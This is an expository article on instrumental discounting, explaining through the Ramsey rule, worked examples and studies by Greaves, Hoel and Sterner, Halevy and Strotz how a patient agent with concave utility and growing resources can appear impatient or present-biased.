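# Instrumental discounting: why an agent with no preference for the present can look impatient

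## What does it mean to discount the future?

To discount the future is to value a later good less than the same good now. People do this when they spend what they could save, lenders when they charge interest, and governments when they weigh the cost of a sea wall against floods fifty years away. Much discounting does not require impatience, the preference for the present over the future that is its everyday explanation. An agent (anything that chooses between options by some standard, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program) may care about every moment equally and still prefer to have its resources early. Instrumental discounting means valuing later resources less because of circumstances rather than their date.

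An agent might take 100 units of something useful today over 104 units a year from now for several reasons. It may care less about what happens next year simply because it is later. If it divides the value of next year's outcomes by 1.05, the 104 units count for only about 99. It may expect to be richer next year, so that 104 more units then would benefit it less than 100 more now. It may be able to lend out the 100 and have 106 in a year. It may doubt that the payer will pay, or that it will still exist to collect. Or it may plan only six months ahead and ignore anything later. Only the first of these reasons is a preference for the present, and someone who sees only the choice cannot tell which reason applies.

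### Utility and resources

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between two things an agent might discount, resources and utility. Resources are what it uses, such as money, food and hours of labour. Utility measures how well things go for it at a given time, by its own standard. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey separated the two in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which asked how much of its income a nation should save. He reasoned, in effect, that someone who can borrow and lend at 5 per cent must be equally pleased with an extra £100 now and an extra £105 in a year, since they can turn either into the other. Their discount rate for money is therefore 5 per cent, whatever their temperament. Their discount rate for utility may be quite different, because an extra pound may add more or less to their utility as their spending changes over the years.

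The discount rate on consumption can be positive even when the rate on utility is zero. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the debate among economists and philosophers, lists the rates that various authorities have used to judge long-term projects. The French Lebegue report of 2005 set the rate on utility at zero but discounted consumption at 4 per cent a year over the first thirty years. It derived the whole 4 per cent from the expectation that people would grow richer, using a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule.

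Philosophers draw the same distinction when they discuss temporal neutrality, the thesis that when a good arrives does not matter in itself. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes John Rawls, who held that mere position in time gives no rational ground for caring more or less about something. Rawls still let a near advantage count for more when it was more certain, and he thought people should consider changes in their situation and capacity for enjoyment. The economist Robert Strotz gave the example of champagne for a birthday. A bottle that comes a week late is worth far less because it misses the birthday, and a temporally neutral person can consistently value it less for that reason.

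### The agent and its arithmetic

Pure time preference means giving a unit of utility less weight only because it comes later. The yearly rate at which the weight falls is δ. With δ at 5 per cent, a pleasure next year counts for about 95 per cent of the same pleasure today. A patient agent has δ = 0, so a toothache next year matters to it as much as the same toothache now.

In each period, the agent uses resources c and gets utility u(c) from them. Utility is concave when each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, as when the first loaf of the day does more for a hungry person than the fifth. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the utility that one more small unit would add, so it falls as resources rise. The elasticity η is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when resources rise by 1 per cent, or η = −c·u″(c)/u′(c). If η = 2, an agent that becomes 1 per cent richer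 values the next unit about 2 per cent less.

Some standard utility functions have the same η at every level of resources:

| η | Utility u(c) | Marginal utility u′(c) | Marginal utility when resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | c | 1 | stays the same |
| 1/2 | 2√c | 1/√c | falls to about 71 per cent |
| 1 (logarithmic) | ln c | 1/c | falls to a half |
| 2 | −1/c | 1/c² | falls to a quarter |

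The minus sign in the last row is harmless, since only differences in utility affect what the agent chooses.

The discount function D(t) is the value now of one small unit of resources that arrives after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. If D(1) = 0.95, the agent would give up at most 0.95 of a small unit today to have one more next year. The units have to be small because a large gain would change how rich the agent is. Some writers use the same letter for the weight on utility, which can cause the confusion Ramsey warned against. Greaves uses separate symbols because a patient agent's weight on utility is 1 at every date, even though D(t) may fall steeply.

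The agent under study maximises the plain sum

u(c₀) + u(c₁) + u(c₂) + … + u(c_T),

where T is the last period and no term carries a weight for its date. If two years swapped their amounts of resources, the total would not change. Concave utility does make the agent dislike unevenness. With logarithmic utility it prefers 100 units in each of two years to 50 in one and 150 in the other, and it does not mind which of the two years is the lean one.

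A plain sum assumes that what happens in one period doesn't change the value of what happens in another. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of a diner who never wants fish twice in a row, even though the second dish would be as enjoyable as the first. This preference hardly seems irrational, but no sum of the values of separate meals can represent it.

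Over a fixed number of periods, the sum of utilities is always finite, but over an infinite number it may grow without limit, and then there may be no plan with the largest total. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from it. If a nation reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, its total shortfall is finite, so plans can be compared without discounting utility.

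### What Ramsey and Samuelson thought they were doing

Ramsey and the American economist Paul Samuelson gave economics its model of discounted utility, but neither recommended it as a guide to conduct. Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He still worked out what follows from a constant discount rate, as a variation on his main problem. In his example, utility counts for half as much after a hundred years and a quarter as much after two hundred. That is a rate of roughly 0.7 per cent a year, which is very low by later standards.

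Ramsey's private view of discounting may have been less severe. *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) discusses an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a closed society he belonged to, in which he seems to have spoken as someone who did discount the future. He may have changed his mind, or made his opinions more presentable for a journal. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao has suggested instead that Ramsey gave his friends his personal rate, while the article dealt with the right rate for a whole society. If Akao is right, Ramsey did not contradict himself, and a person can condemn pure time preference in a government while admitting to some of it themselves.

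Samuelson's 1937 version describes a single decision maker who discounts all utility at one constant rate, an assumption he made for simplicity. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts that he added that the idea that such an exercise could influence ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". Within a few decades, many economists were nonetheless treating the constant rate as the rational way to discount.

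### A mistake, or a permissible taste?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, took Ramsey's side in "Against Discount Rates", a blog post of 21 January 2008. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, passes on a one-line summary: we should not care less about the future than about the present. Yudkowsky accepted discounts that reflect inflation, the return on other investments or the chance of a catastrophe, but objected to a discount built into what an agent ultimately wants. He thought it plain discrimination, on a par with discrimination by race, to value clean water for a poor family in 2008 at 5 per cent more than clean water for a similar family in 2009. Because the discount compounds, a weight that falls by 5 per cent a year is down to about 1/169 after a century, so the torture of one person now would outweigh the torture of 168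 people then.

The economist Robin Hanson took the other side in "For Discount Rates", arguing from how people behave. In a passage from about 2008 that *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes, he considered money invested at 2 per cent a year for 12,000 years. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone is there to receive it, the expected return is a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, yet hardly anyone is eager to invest on these terms. Hanson asked how people can then claim to care about the distant future at all, and in what sense it is moral to care about it almost as much as about the present.

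This argument moves too quickly from what people do to what they care about. People may turn down such an investment because they doubt that any fund could last 12,000 years, or because they expect its heirs to be rich already. The example of the 100 and the 104 units raised the same problem: behaviour shows how someone discounts resources, but inferring δ from it takes further assumptions. Yudkowsky's claim was in any case about how much people should care, which can't be determined from how much they save. Hanson's point about representatives is stronger. He wrote that someone who acts for a group should not assume that its members care much about the far future when their own spending suggests otherwise.

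Greaves reports an argument against a positive δ from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose a woman, Sarah, could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is better according to the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, but a positive δ can rank the earlier life higher. At 1 per cent a year, Sarah's life a hundred years later would need about 2.7 times as much well-being to count as equal.

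Anyone who accepts pure time preference must decide how to treat the past. If the weight given to an event falls steadily from past to future, deaths in 1600 were worse than deaths today, which is absurd. If the agent discounts only what is still in the future when it judges, it can foresee its own regrets. Greaves imagines Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts future utility by 60 per cent a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday (worth 0.4 to him) over two on Wednesday (worth 0.32 together). By Wednesday he gives past and present pleasures full weight and wishes he had chosen the two. Greaves thinks this is arguably less serious than making a plan and then trying to back out of it, and the regret does seem minor if Ben really cares less about Wednesday.

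On the other side, Kenneth Arrow and others hold that morality permits people to favour their own generation, much as it permits them to favour their own families. The usual reply is that future utility can be just as valuable as present utility without anyone having a duty to maximise the total. Arrow also thought the patient view was too demanding. He calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, it would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for their successors. Ramsey had already noticed this problem. In his own illustration, a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Some economists instead keep δ at zero and conclude from these figures that utility must be more concave than Arrow supposed. The savings would go to people who are already richer than the savers, so a higher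 η lowers the required saving without a positive δ.

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, took up the dispute around 2010 and 2011 and used the phrase "instrumental discounting". One of them compared getting something early to having energy or gold. He argued that an agent that knows its final goals will work out how much such things are worth, so nobody needs to write a discount into those goals. His opponent agreed that discounting is often instrumental but denied that it always is. He pointed out that treating every moment of judgement alike shows only that a life one year away must count the same whether one judges now or a century from now, not that a life next year and a life in 101 years must count the same today. That seems right, so a rate of zero needs its own argument, such as impartiality or the case of Sarah.

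The first commenter listed death, ageing, uncertainty about the future and the difficulty of influencing it as causes of instrumental discounting. He left out growth discounting, which comes from concave utility and growing resources. Growth discounting requires none of the causes he listed, so it would affect even an agent that never ages, foresees everything and is certain that the 104 units will arrive.

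## Why is a later gain worth less to an agent whose resources are growing?

Suppose a patient agent uses 100 units of resources this year, and its resources grow by 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. It will use about 105 units next year, 165 in year 10 and 272 in year 20. Someone offers it one extra unit, either now or in year 20. The agent has to use the unit when it arrives, and cannot store it, lend it or borrow against it.

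If its utility is logarithmic, the agent values an extra unit in year 20 at only 0.37 of a unit now. Going from 100 units to 101 now adds 0.00995 to its utility, while going from 272 to 273 in year 20 adds 0.00367, which is 37 per cent as much. The date doesn't affect this calculation, so an extra unit next year would also be worth only 0.37 of a unit now if the agent were going to be using 272 units by then.

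### The derivation

With marginal utility u′(c), a small amount x that arrives at date t adds x·u′(c_t) to the agent's total, and the same amount now adds x·u′(c₀). The discount function is the ratio of the two:

D(t) = u′(c_t) / u′(c₀)

For utility functions with a constant elasticity, u′(c) = c^(−η), so

D(t) = (c_t / c₀)^(−η)

If resources grow at a steady rate g, then c_t = c₀·e^(gt), and

D(t) = e^(−ηgt)

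The agent's resources grow by g per cent a year, and each 1 per cent increase lowers marginal utility by η per cent, so the value of an extra unit falls at a rate of ηg per cent a year. With growth of 5 per cent and η = 1, the rate is 5 per cent, and after twenty years D, the value of a unit relative to one today, has fallen to e^(−1), or 0.37. With η = 2, the rate is 10 per cent and D falls to 0.14 over the same period. With η = 0, D stays at 1. Resources growing at 5 per cent a year double about every fourteen years, so with η = 1 the value of a unit halves about every fourteen years too.

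An agent with pure time preference also multiplies utility at date t by e^(−δt). Its discount function is

D(t) = e^(−δt) · e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The formula δ + ηg is called the Ramsey rule. Greaves derives it the same way, from the ratio of marginal utilities at two dates. The rule gives the discount rate at each moment even when growth is irregular, although D(t) is then no longer a simple exponential. The rule treats g as given, but when an agent chooses how much to save, its growth depends partly on δ, as Lee, McKitrick and Stengos (2023) point out in *Changing the Discount Rate by Adjusting the Pure Rate of Time Preference*.

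*Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006) treats the Ramsey rate, r, as a minimum return. A society that gives up one unit of consumption this year needs at least 1 + r units next year to be no worse off. In the paper's example, δ is 1 per cent, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2.5 per cent a year, so r is 4.75 per cent. Growth discounting supplies 3.75 of those points. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used a much lower rate of 1.4 per cent. Of this, 1.3 points came from growth of 1.3 per cent with η = 1. The other 0.1 points, Greaves notes, were for the risk of human extinction and not for pure time preference, so the whole rate is instrumental.

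Since the rule is a sum, agents can have the same discount rate for different reasons. An agent with δ = 0, η = 1 and growth of 5 per cent discounts at 5 per cent a year. So does an impatient agent with δ = 5 per cent whose resources never change. Both would choose 100 units now over 104 next year, provided that 100 units is small compared with what they already have.

The formula can be far off for large amounts. Suppose the agent with logarithmic utility, using 100 units now and 272 in year 20, could get 100 extra units then. Multiplying by 0.37 suggests that it would give up 37 units now, but it would stop at about 27, because each later unit adds less value than the one before and each unit given up now takes away more. Greaves raises the same problem for global climate policy, which could change the whole path of consumption. Evaluating such a policy requires comparing total value with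 and without it, though calculations with small changes can still indicate whether a plan does too much or too little, as long as value has a single peak.

### Growing resources and concave utility

An agent with linear utility does not discount, however fast its resources grow, because its ten-thousandth unit adds as much utility as its first. An agent with concave utility also does not discount if its resources stay level.

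If resources shrink, the effect reverses. If the stream of 100 units falls by 5 per cent a year, the agent has only about 37 units in year 20. An extra unit in that year is worth 2.7 units now if η = 1, and 7.4 if η = 2. Someone who expects to be poor in retirement may reasonably prefer a sum at seventy to the same sum at forty. An observer who knew nothing of their prospects might think they were unusually patient, or even that they preferred the future. The effect can outweigh some pure time preference for the present. With Hoel and Sterner's δ of 1 per cent and η of 1.5, the Ramsey rate is negative once consumption falls by more than about 0.67 per cent a year.

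When the agent is a whole society, growth discounting should depend on how much richer or poorer the beneficiaries are than the people who pay. Average consumption may rise for a century while a particular project takes from people who are rich today to help people who will be poor. Suppose a household that consumes 40,000 a year pays for a sea wall that will protect a household consuming 20,000 a year fifty years from now. With η = 1, an extra unit of consumption counts twice as much for the later household, whatever has happened to the average. Greaves thinks climate change is roughly like this, because the richest people alive would bear most of the cost of cutting emissions and many of the beneficiaries would be poor. If so, growth discounting based on average consumption is too steep.

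### Concavity in what?

The derivation also requires utility to be concave in each period's resources, because an agent can have sharply diminishing returns to its total resources and still not care when they arrive.

Consider a collector who cares only about the size of her stamp collection at her death, and whose utility is the logarithm of that size. She adds more stamps every year. She has no reason to prefer a stamp now to one in year 20, because either would add one stamp to the final collection. An extra stamp adds less utility to a large collection than to a small one, but only the final size matters to her, so a stamp is not worth more for arriving while the collection is still small.

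In symbols, her objective is ln(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T). One more unit at any date t adds 1/(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T), which does not depend on t. If the stream starts at 100 units and grows by 5 per cent a year, the total for years 0 to 20 is about 3,600 units, and an extra unit adds about 0.00028 whether it comes in year 0 or year 20. Any other increasing function of the total, however concave, also gives D(t) = 1 at every date.

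If the collector enjoyed her whole collection every year, she would want the stamp early so she could enjoy it for more years. This reason to acquire durable things soon is separate from growth discounting, which applies even to something the agent uses up at once.

There is an intermediate case, in which an agent first adds up concave utilities from each period and then applies a second concave function f to the sum:

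f(u(c₀) + u(c₁) + … + u(c_T))

An extra unit at date t now adds f′·u′(c_t), where f′ is the slope of f at the agent's total. Since f′ is the same for every date, it cancels from the ratio, and D(t) is still u′(c_t)/u′(c₀). So f has no effect on the timing of the agent's gains.

This distinction comes up in Greaves's discussion of prioritarianism, the moral view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A prioritarian can apply the extra concavity either to how well off people are at each moment or to how well their lives go as a whole. Applying it to each moment makes growth discounting steeper. For example, take u(c) = 2√c, for which η = 1/2, and let the extra concave function f be the logarithm. Then f(u(c)) equals half of ln c plus a constant, so its elasticity is 1, and with growth of 5 per cent the discount rate rises from 2.5 to 5 per cent. Applying the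 extra concavity to whole lives does not change the rate for gains within one person's life, but it can still affect comparisons between people, since someone born later may have a better life overall.

### Fixed gains and proportional gains

One extra unit is the same amount whenever it arrives, but other gains grow with the agent's resources. A farmer who finds a way to lose 1 per cent less of the harvest to pests gains a little grain on a small farm and a lot on a large one. The agent's attitude to timing can be quite different for gains that grow in this way.

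A 1 per cent rise in resources at date t amounts to 0.01·c_t units, each of which adds u′(c_t). With u′(c) = c^(−η), the gain in utility is 0.01·c_t^(1−η). Dividing by the value of a 1 per cent rise now gives

(c_t / c₀)^(1−η) = e^(−(η−1)gt)

so a patient agent discounts proportional gains at the rate (η − 1)g. If η = 1 the rate is zero. In year 20 a 1 per cent rise is worth 2.72 extra units for every unit that it would bring now, but each of them does only 0.37 as much, and the two effects cancel. These are the values for the agent whose resources grow by 5 per cent a year, with the same kind of gain now set at 1:

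| η | One extra unit in year 20 | A 1 per cent rise in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

With η below 1, the agent would rather have a 1 per cent rise in its resources later, when it brings more units. With η = 2, it prefers the rise early, but discounts it at 5 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for a fixed unit. Pure time preference adds δ to the rate in both columns.

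So an agent with logarithmic utility would look clearly impatient to an experimenter who offered it fixed payments, but would seem to have no time preference if the choice were between percentage increases. A choice between an early and a late gain therefore cannot be classed as patient or impatient until we know whether the gain grows with the agent's resources, which is often unclear in practice. For example, training might raise someone's earnings by a fixed sum or by a fixed percentage, and the case for taking it early is much stronger if it adds a fixed sum.

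### A rate for each good

Most agents use several kinds of resource, which may grow at different speeds. Suppose that a woman's spending money grows by 5 per cent a year while her free evenings stay at three a week, and that her utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two. An extra £10 in twenty years adds about 0.38 times as much utility as an extra £10 now, while an extra free evening adds the same amount at either time. She therefore discounts money at about 5 per cent a year and evenings at zero.

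She could also value both evenings in money. As she grows richer, she will pay more for an evening off, and with these utilities the price she will pay rises by 5 per cent a year. An evening in year 20 is therefore worth 2.72 times as many pounds to her as an evening now, but each of those later pounds is worth only 0.37 of a pound now. The two evenings are worth the same to her, so her discount rate for evenings is again zero. She would be wrong to value the later evening at today's price and then discount it at the rate for money, which would make it look worth only 0.37 of an evening now.

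Hoel and Sterner built a model of this for environmental policy. People in it use ordinary goods, which grow at the rate g_C, and environmental quality, which grows at the rate g_E. How easily one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of the environmental good rose by 1 per cent relative to other goods, people who could buy it in a market would cut their purchases of it by σ per cent relative to the rest. A low σ means that more products are a poor substitute for clean water. In the model the relative price of environmental quality rises each year at the rate

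p = (g_C − g_E) / σ

and the rate at which to discount an environmental gain is r − p, where r is the discount rate on ordinary goods.

They assumed that ordinary goods grow by 2.5 per cent a year, environmental quality stays constant, and δ = 1 per cent. With η = 1.5, the plain Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4.75 per cent. If σ = 0.5, the price of environmental quality rises by 5 per cent a year, and the average discount rate on environmental gains over a century is 0.12 per cent. If σ = 1.5, substitution is easy, the price rises more slowly, and the average rate is 2.94 per cent.

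When η and σ are both 1, the rate on ordinary goods is 3.5 per cent and the price rises by 2.5 per cent, which leaves 1 per cent, the value of δ. A patient society would not discount environmental gains in this case, for the same reason that the woman does not discount her evenings.

Scarcity also affects the discount rate on ordinary goods. With η = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, that rate averages 5.12 per cent instead of 4.75, because extra goods lose value faster when they cannot make up for the scarce one. In the same example, environmental quality accounts for a tenth of the value of everything people consume at the start, half after 90 years and nine tenths after 180, even though its quantity never changes. The discount rate on environmental quality falls further if the environment deteriorates. With these values of δ and η, a steady decline of 0.67 per cent a year would bring that rate to zero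 in the long run, so the same environmental damage would count equally at any distant date.

Although the general point does not depend on σ, these figures depend heavily on it, and Hoel and Sterner offer a plausible range for it but no measurement. Greaves warns that policy analysts often value future environmental improvements by asking people what they would pay for one today, which ignores the change in relative prices. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, also used changing relative prices to argue that one can reach the Stern Review's conclusions without its low discount rate, if future scarcity raises the value of what climate change destroys.

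### How large is η?

For many purposes, the size of growth discounting depends mainly on η, which economists have tried to measure in people in several ways. Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun about carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Suppose one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. Taking £40,000 from the richer person gets only £10,000 to the poorer one, which leaves them with £60,000 and £30,000. Someone who finds the two situations equally good is committed to an η of about 1.2. Someone with a higher η would accept the transfer, even if slightly more money were lost along the way.

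Other estimates rely on behaviour. People buy insurance at a price above their expected losses, and the more concave their utility is, the more they should be willing to pay. Christian Gollier inferred an η between 2 and 4 from such behaviour. η can also be estimated from income tax, assuming that a government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If η is 1, this means taking the same percentage of every income, and a higher η means taking a higher percentage from the rich. Stern used this method to calculate an η of 1.97 from British taxes in 1973–4, and Cowell and Gardiner later calculated 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. It seems unlikely that an extra pound had come to mean so much more to the rich in the meantime. The politics of taxation had changed, and the method cannot distinguish a political change from a change in η.

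Groom and Maddison's *Non-Identical Quadruplets* (2015) gives new estimates of η for the United Kingdom, based on income tax, the way households shift spending between years, the demand for particular goods, and surveys of life satisfaction. The combined best guess was 1.5, with a margin of error that excluded 1, the value the British Treasury was using. If an agent's resources grow by 5 per cent a year, a unit in year 20 would be worth 0.22 of a unit now with an η of 1.5, 0.30 with Okun's 1.2, and less than 0.02 with the top of Gollier's range.

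Economists can also use the Ramsey rule to infer η from market returns, but the result depends on the δ they assume. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the Stern Review's assumptions were inconsistent with even a 4 per cent market return. With Stern's growth rate of 1.3 per cent, matching that return would require either a δ of 2.7 per cent with η = 1, or an η of 3 with Stern's tiny δ. The data also do not fit a single constant η. When Lee and colleagues fitted the rule to American interest rates and consumption from 1930 to 2015, letting both δ and η vary over time, their estimate of η began below zero, peaked around 1980 and ended at a small positive value. They considered the early estimates unreliable, since a negative η would mean that people value an extra dollar more as they get richer.

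The standard model uses one number, η, for three attitudes that need not go together: dislike of risk, of inequality between people living at the same time, and of inequality between periods. An agent with η = 1 that faces an even chance of 50 or 150 units would accept about 87 for certain instead, and one with η = 2 would accept 75. But disliking a gamble is not obviously the same as disliking a rising income. A person might insure everything they own and still be content to live on little in their twenties and a lot in their fifties. Greaves discusses models that give risk and time separate parameters, as well as arguments by the economist John Harsanyi that attitudes to risk and to inequality between people are closely linked. Growth discounting depends on the attitude to inequality between periods, so Gollier's figures from insurance bear on it only if that attitude matches the attitude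 to risk. Evidence of how people spread their spending over time is more relevant.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes the more basic objection that it is "logically flawed" to infer from people's dislike of risk how fast their marginal utility falls. Someone who picks the gamble with the highest expected utility also picks the one with the highest value of any increasing function of expected utility, so their choices reveal the order of their preferences but not how much better off one outcome makes them than another. Some philosophers, including John Broome, infer these differences by also assuming that people are neutral towards risk in their own well-being, but no observed choice could establish that assumption.

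Hammitt extends the objection to choices over time. People may even out their spending because an extra pound does them less good in a rich year, or because they like steady spending for its own sake. The discount function is the same either way, because applying an increasing function to the agent's total does not change the rate at which it trades resources at one date for resources at another. If an agent with δ = 0 is indifferent between a small extra amount now and 2.7 times that amount in year 20, its D(20) is 0.37 on either account. The objection does mean that diminishing benefit from each extra unit is only one possible reason for the trade.

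## What shape does this discounting take, and does it make choices reverse?

An agent whose resources grow by a steady percentage discounts later units exponentially, but many agents' resources don't grow that way. A clerk on a pay scale may get the same rise in pounds every year, and a student's income may jump once and then stay level. As long as η is constant, the formula D(t) = (c_t/c₀)^(−η) gives a different discount curve for each growth path. Some of these curves have the same shape as those psychologists fit to the choices of impatient people.

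### From growth path to discount curve

If resources rise by the same number of units each year, then c_t = c₀(1 + kt), where k is the yearly rise as a fraction of today's resources. With η = 1, the discount function is

D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

When η = 1, the discount curve is 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbola of the kind psychologists widely use to describe human discounting. The discount rate at date t is k/(1 + kt). It falls over time because the same rise of 5 units is 5 per cent of 100 but less than 1 per cent of 600. For other values of η, the curve is (1 + kt)^(−η) and the rate is η times as high.

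If an agent's resources level off, the discount rate falls to zero and D(t) stops falling. Suppose the resources start at 100 units and approach a ceiling of 200, with the gap closing by 5 per cent a year. With η = 1, a unit in the far future is worth half a unit now, and it hardly matters whether it comes in year 200 or year 300. The table compares three agents with η = 1 whose resources all start at 100 units and initially grow by 5 per cent a year.

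| Path of resources | Discount rate in year 0 | in year 20 | in year 100 | D(20) | D(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 5 per cent | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| A rise of 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 0.83% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Levelling off at 200 units | 5% | 1.1% | 0.02% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A single jump in resources gives the curve that economists often use to model present bias, an extra preference for whatever is immediate. Their model gives present utility full weight and multiplies all later utility by a factor β below 1. A patient student with logarithmic utility who lives on 100 units this year and expects 125 in every later year has the same curve with β = 0.8, since D(t) is 0.8 at every later date. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, extend the model by applying the extra factor again in each of several opening periods. The student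 would have that curve if resources rose by 25 per cent a year for a few years and then stayed level.

Any falling discount curve could come from a patient agent with concave utility, because we can solve the formula for the resources that would produce it: c_t = c₀·D(t)^(−1/η). Noor (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model*, makes a more general version of this point about experiments in which people choose between dated sums of money. Researchers usually infer a person's weight on later utility directly from these choices, which is correct only if an extra dollar adds the same utility at every date. Noor shows that without this assumption, almost any sensible ranking of dated sums fits a constant discount rate on utility.

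### A choice that seems to reverse

The agent whose resources rise from 100 units by 5 units every year has logarithmic utility and no pure time preference. In year 0, someone offers it 1 extra unit immediately or 1.03 extra units next year. The immediate unit would add about 1/100 = 0.0100 to its utility, and the 1.03 units next year would add about 1.03/105 = 0.0098, so it takes the immediate unit.

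Still in year 0, the agent considers a choice between 1 unit in year 100 and 1.03 units in year 101. It will be using 600 units in year 100 and 605 in year 101. The earlier option would add 1/600 = 0.00167 and the later one 1.03/605 = 0.00170, so this time it prefers to wait. It would make the same choice for any pair of consecutive years from year 14 on, when the yearly rise of 5 units is less than 3 per cent of what it uses.

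Although this pattern usually counts as a sign of weak will, the agent keeps to its plan to wait. When year 100 arrives, it still compares 1/600 with 1.03/605 and still waits, because neither number depends on the year in which it makes the comparison. An observer might have expected it to take the earlier unit instead.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes the three properties involved in this example. Stationarity means that, at any one moment of judgement, delaying two options equally doesn't change how a person ranks them. Time invariance means that rankings depend only on how far away the options are from the moment of judgement, so someone who prefers 1 unit immediately to 1.03 a year later has that preference every year. Time consistency means that a person's ranking of options with fixed dates doesn't change as time passes.

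The next table compares the patient agent with a hyperbolic discounter, whose resources stay constant but who multiplies utility s years away by 1/(1 + 0.05s). In year 0 the two have identical discount curves.

| Year of the question | Options | Patient agent with rising resources | Hyperbolic discounter with level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit in year 0 or 1.03 in year 1 | 1 unit | 1 unit |
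| 0 | 1 unit in year 100 or 1.03 in year 101 | 1.03 units | 1.03 units |
| 100 | 1 unit in year 100 or 1.03 in year 101 | 1.03 units | 1 unit |

The patient agent and the hyperbolic discounter both break stationarity, since each gives two different answers in year 0. The patient agent also breaks time invariance, because it takes an immediate unit in year 0 and refuses one in year 100. It keeps time consistency, because it ranks the payments in years 100 and 101 the same way whenever someone asks. The hyperbolic discounter keeps time invariance but breaks time consistency.

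Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third, so nobody can break exactly one of them. In the table, each property requires two of the three answers to match, and if two pairs match, the remaining pair must match as well. A failure of stationarity therefore implies that a person will overturn their plans, but only if the person is time invariant. Many writers have drawn this conclusion without that condition, which may well fail for someone whose resources are growing.

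The difference matters because an agent that overturns its plans can lose money to a trader. Suppose each agent is due to receive 1 unit in year 100. In year 0, either would pay a small fee to exchange it for 1.03 units in year 101. In year 100, the hyperbolic discounter would pay again to change back, leaving it with its original payment minus two fees. The patient agent would pay only once and keep the larger payment. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* also points out that nobody can exploit people in this way if they violate stationarity but stick to their choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further, arguing that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement but stationarity has none.

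An experimenter has to question the same people twice to observe all three properties. Halevy asked first-year economics students in Vancouver to choose between $100 and various sums of up to $110 a week later. On the first day, they made this choice once with the $100 available immediately and once with it four weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again between an immediate $100 and the larger sums. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 switched to the later payment at the same sum every time. Another 15 had the patient agent's pattern, breaking stationarity and time invariance but keeping time consistency. Twelve broke stationarity and time consistency but kept time invariance, and only 3 of those were more impatient about immediate money, as the textbook account of present bias predicts. Another 25 were stationary but changed their minds later, and the remaining 24 satisfied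 none of the properties.

An experiment on the first day alone would have misclassified both the 15, who looked likely to reverse their plans, and the 25, who looked consistent. The exact numbers count even a one-dollar difference between answers. Ignoring differences that small raises the share of time-consistent students from 48 to 60 per cent. The 15 are not evidence of growth discounting, since about half of them were more patient about the immediate choice than about the later one. Halevy suggests that some students doubted at first whether they would be paid, while others thought they might miss a class near the end of term.

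The patient agent's consistency also depends on correct expectations. Suppose it expects to have 600 units in year 100, but when that year comes it has only 120 and will have 125 the year after. A unit at once is then worth about 1.04 units a year later, so the agent takes the earlier payment that it had planned to refuse. Noor notes that if people generally underestimate how much they will need extra money later, they will appear patient about distant choices in experiments and less patient as the dates approach. They would seem to lack self-control because they had misjudged their future income.

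### When does an agent keep to its plan?

Strotz (1955) proved the best-known result on this question in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. In his model, a person has a fixed stock to use up over a given period, makes the best plan today, and is free to reconsider it later. Total utility is a weighted sum of the utility at each moment, and each weight depends only on how far away that moment is. Nothing is uncertain, and the utility of using a given amount on a given date does not change as that date approaches. Strotz proved that under these conditions the person will keep confirming the original plan only if the weight falls at a constant rate, that is, exponentially.

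Someone dividing a stock between years 100 and 101 needs to know how much utility in year 101 counts relative to utility in year 100. For the hyperbolic discounter, this ratio is 6/6.05, or 0.992, when it judges in year 0, and 1/1.05, or 0.952, when it judges in year 100. So when year 100 arrives, it wants to move some of the stock from year 101 to year 100. With exponential weights, the ratio is the same whichever year the agent judges in. The ratio is also constant for a patient agent, because it weights every year equally.

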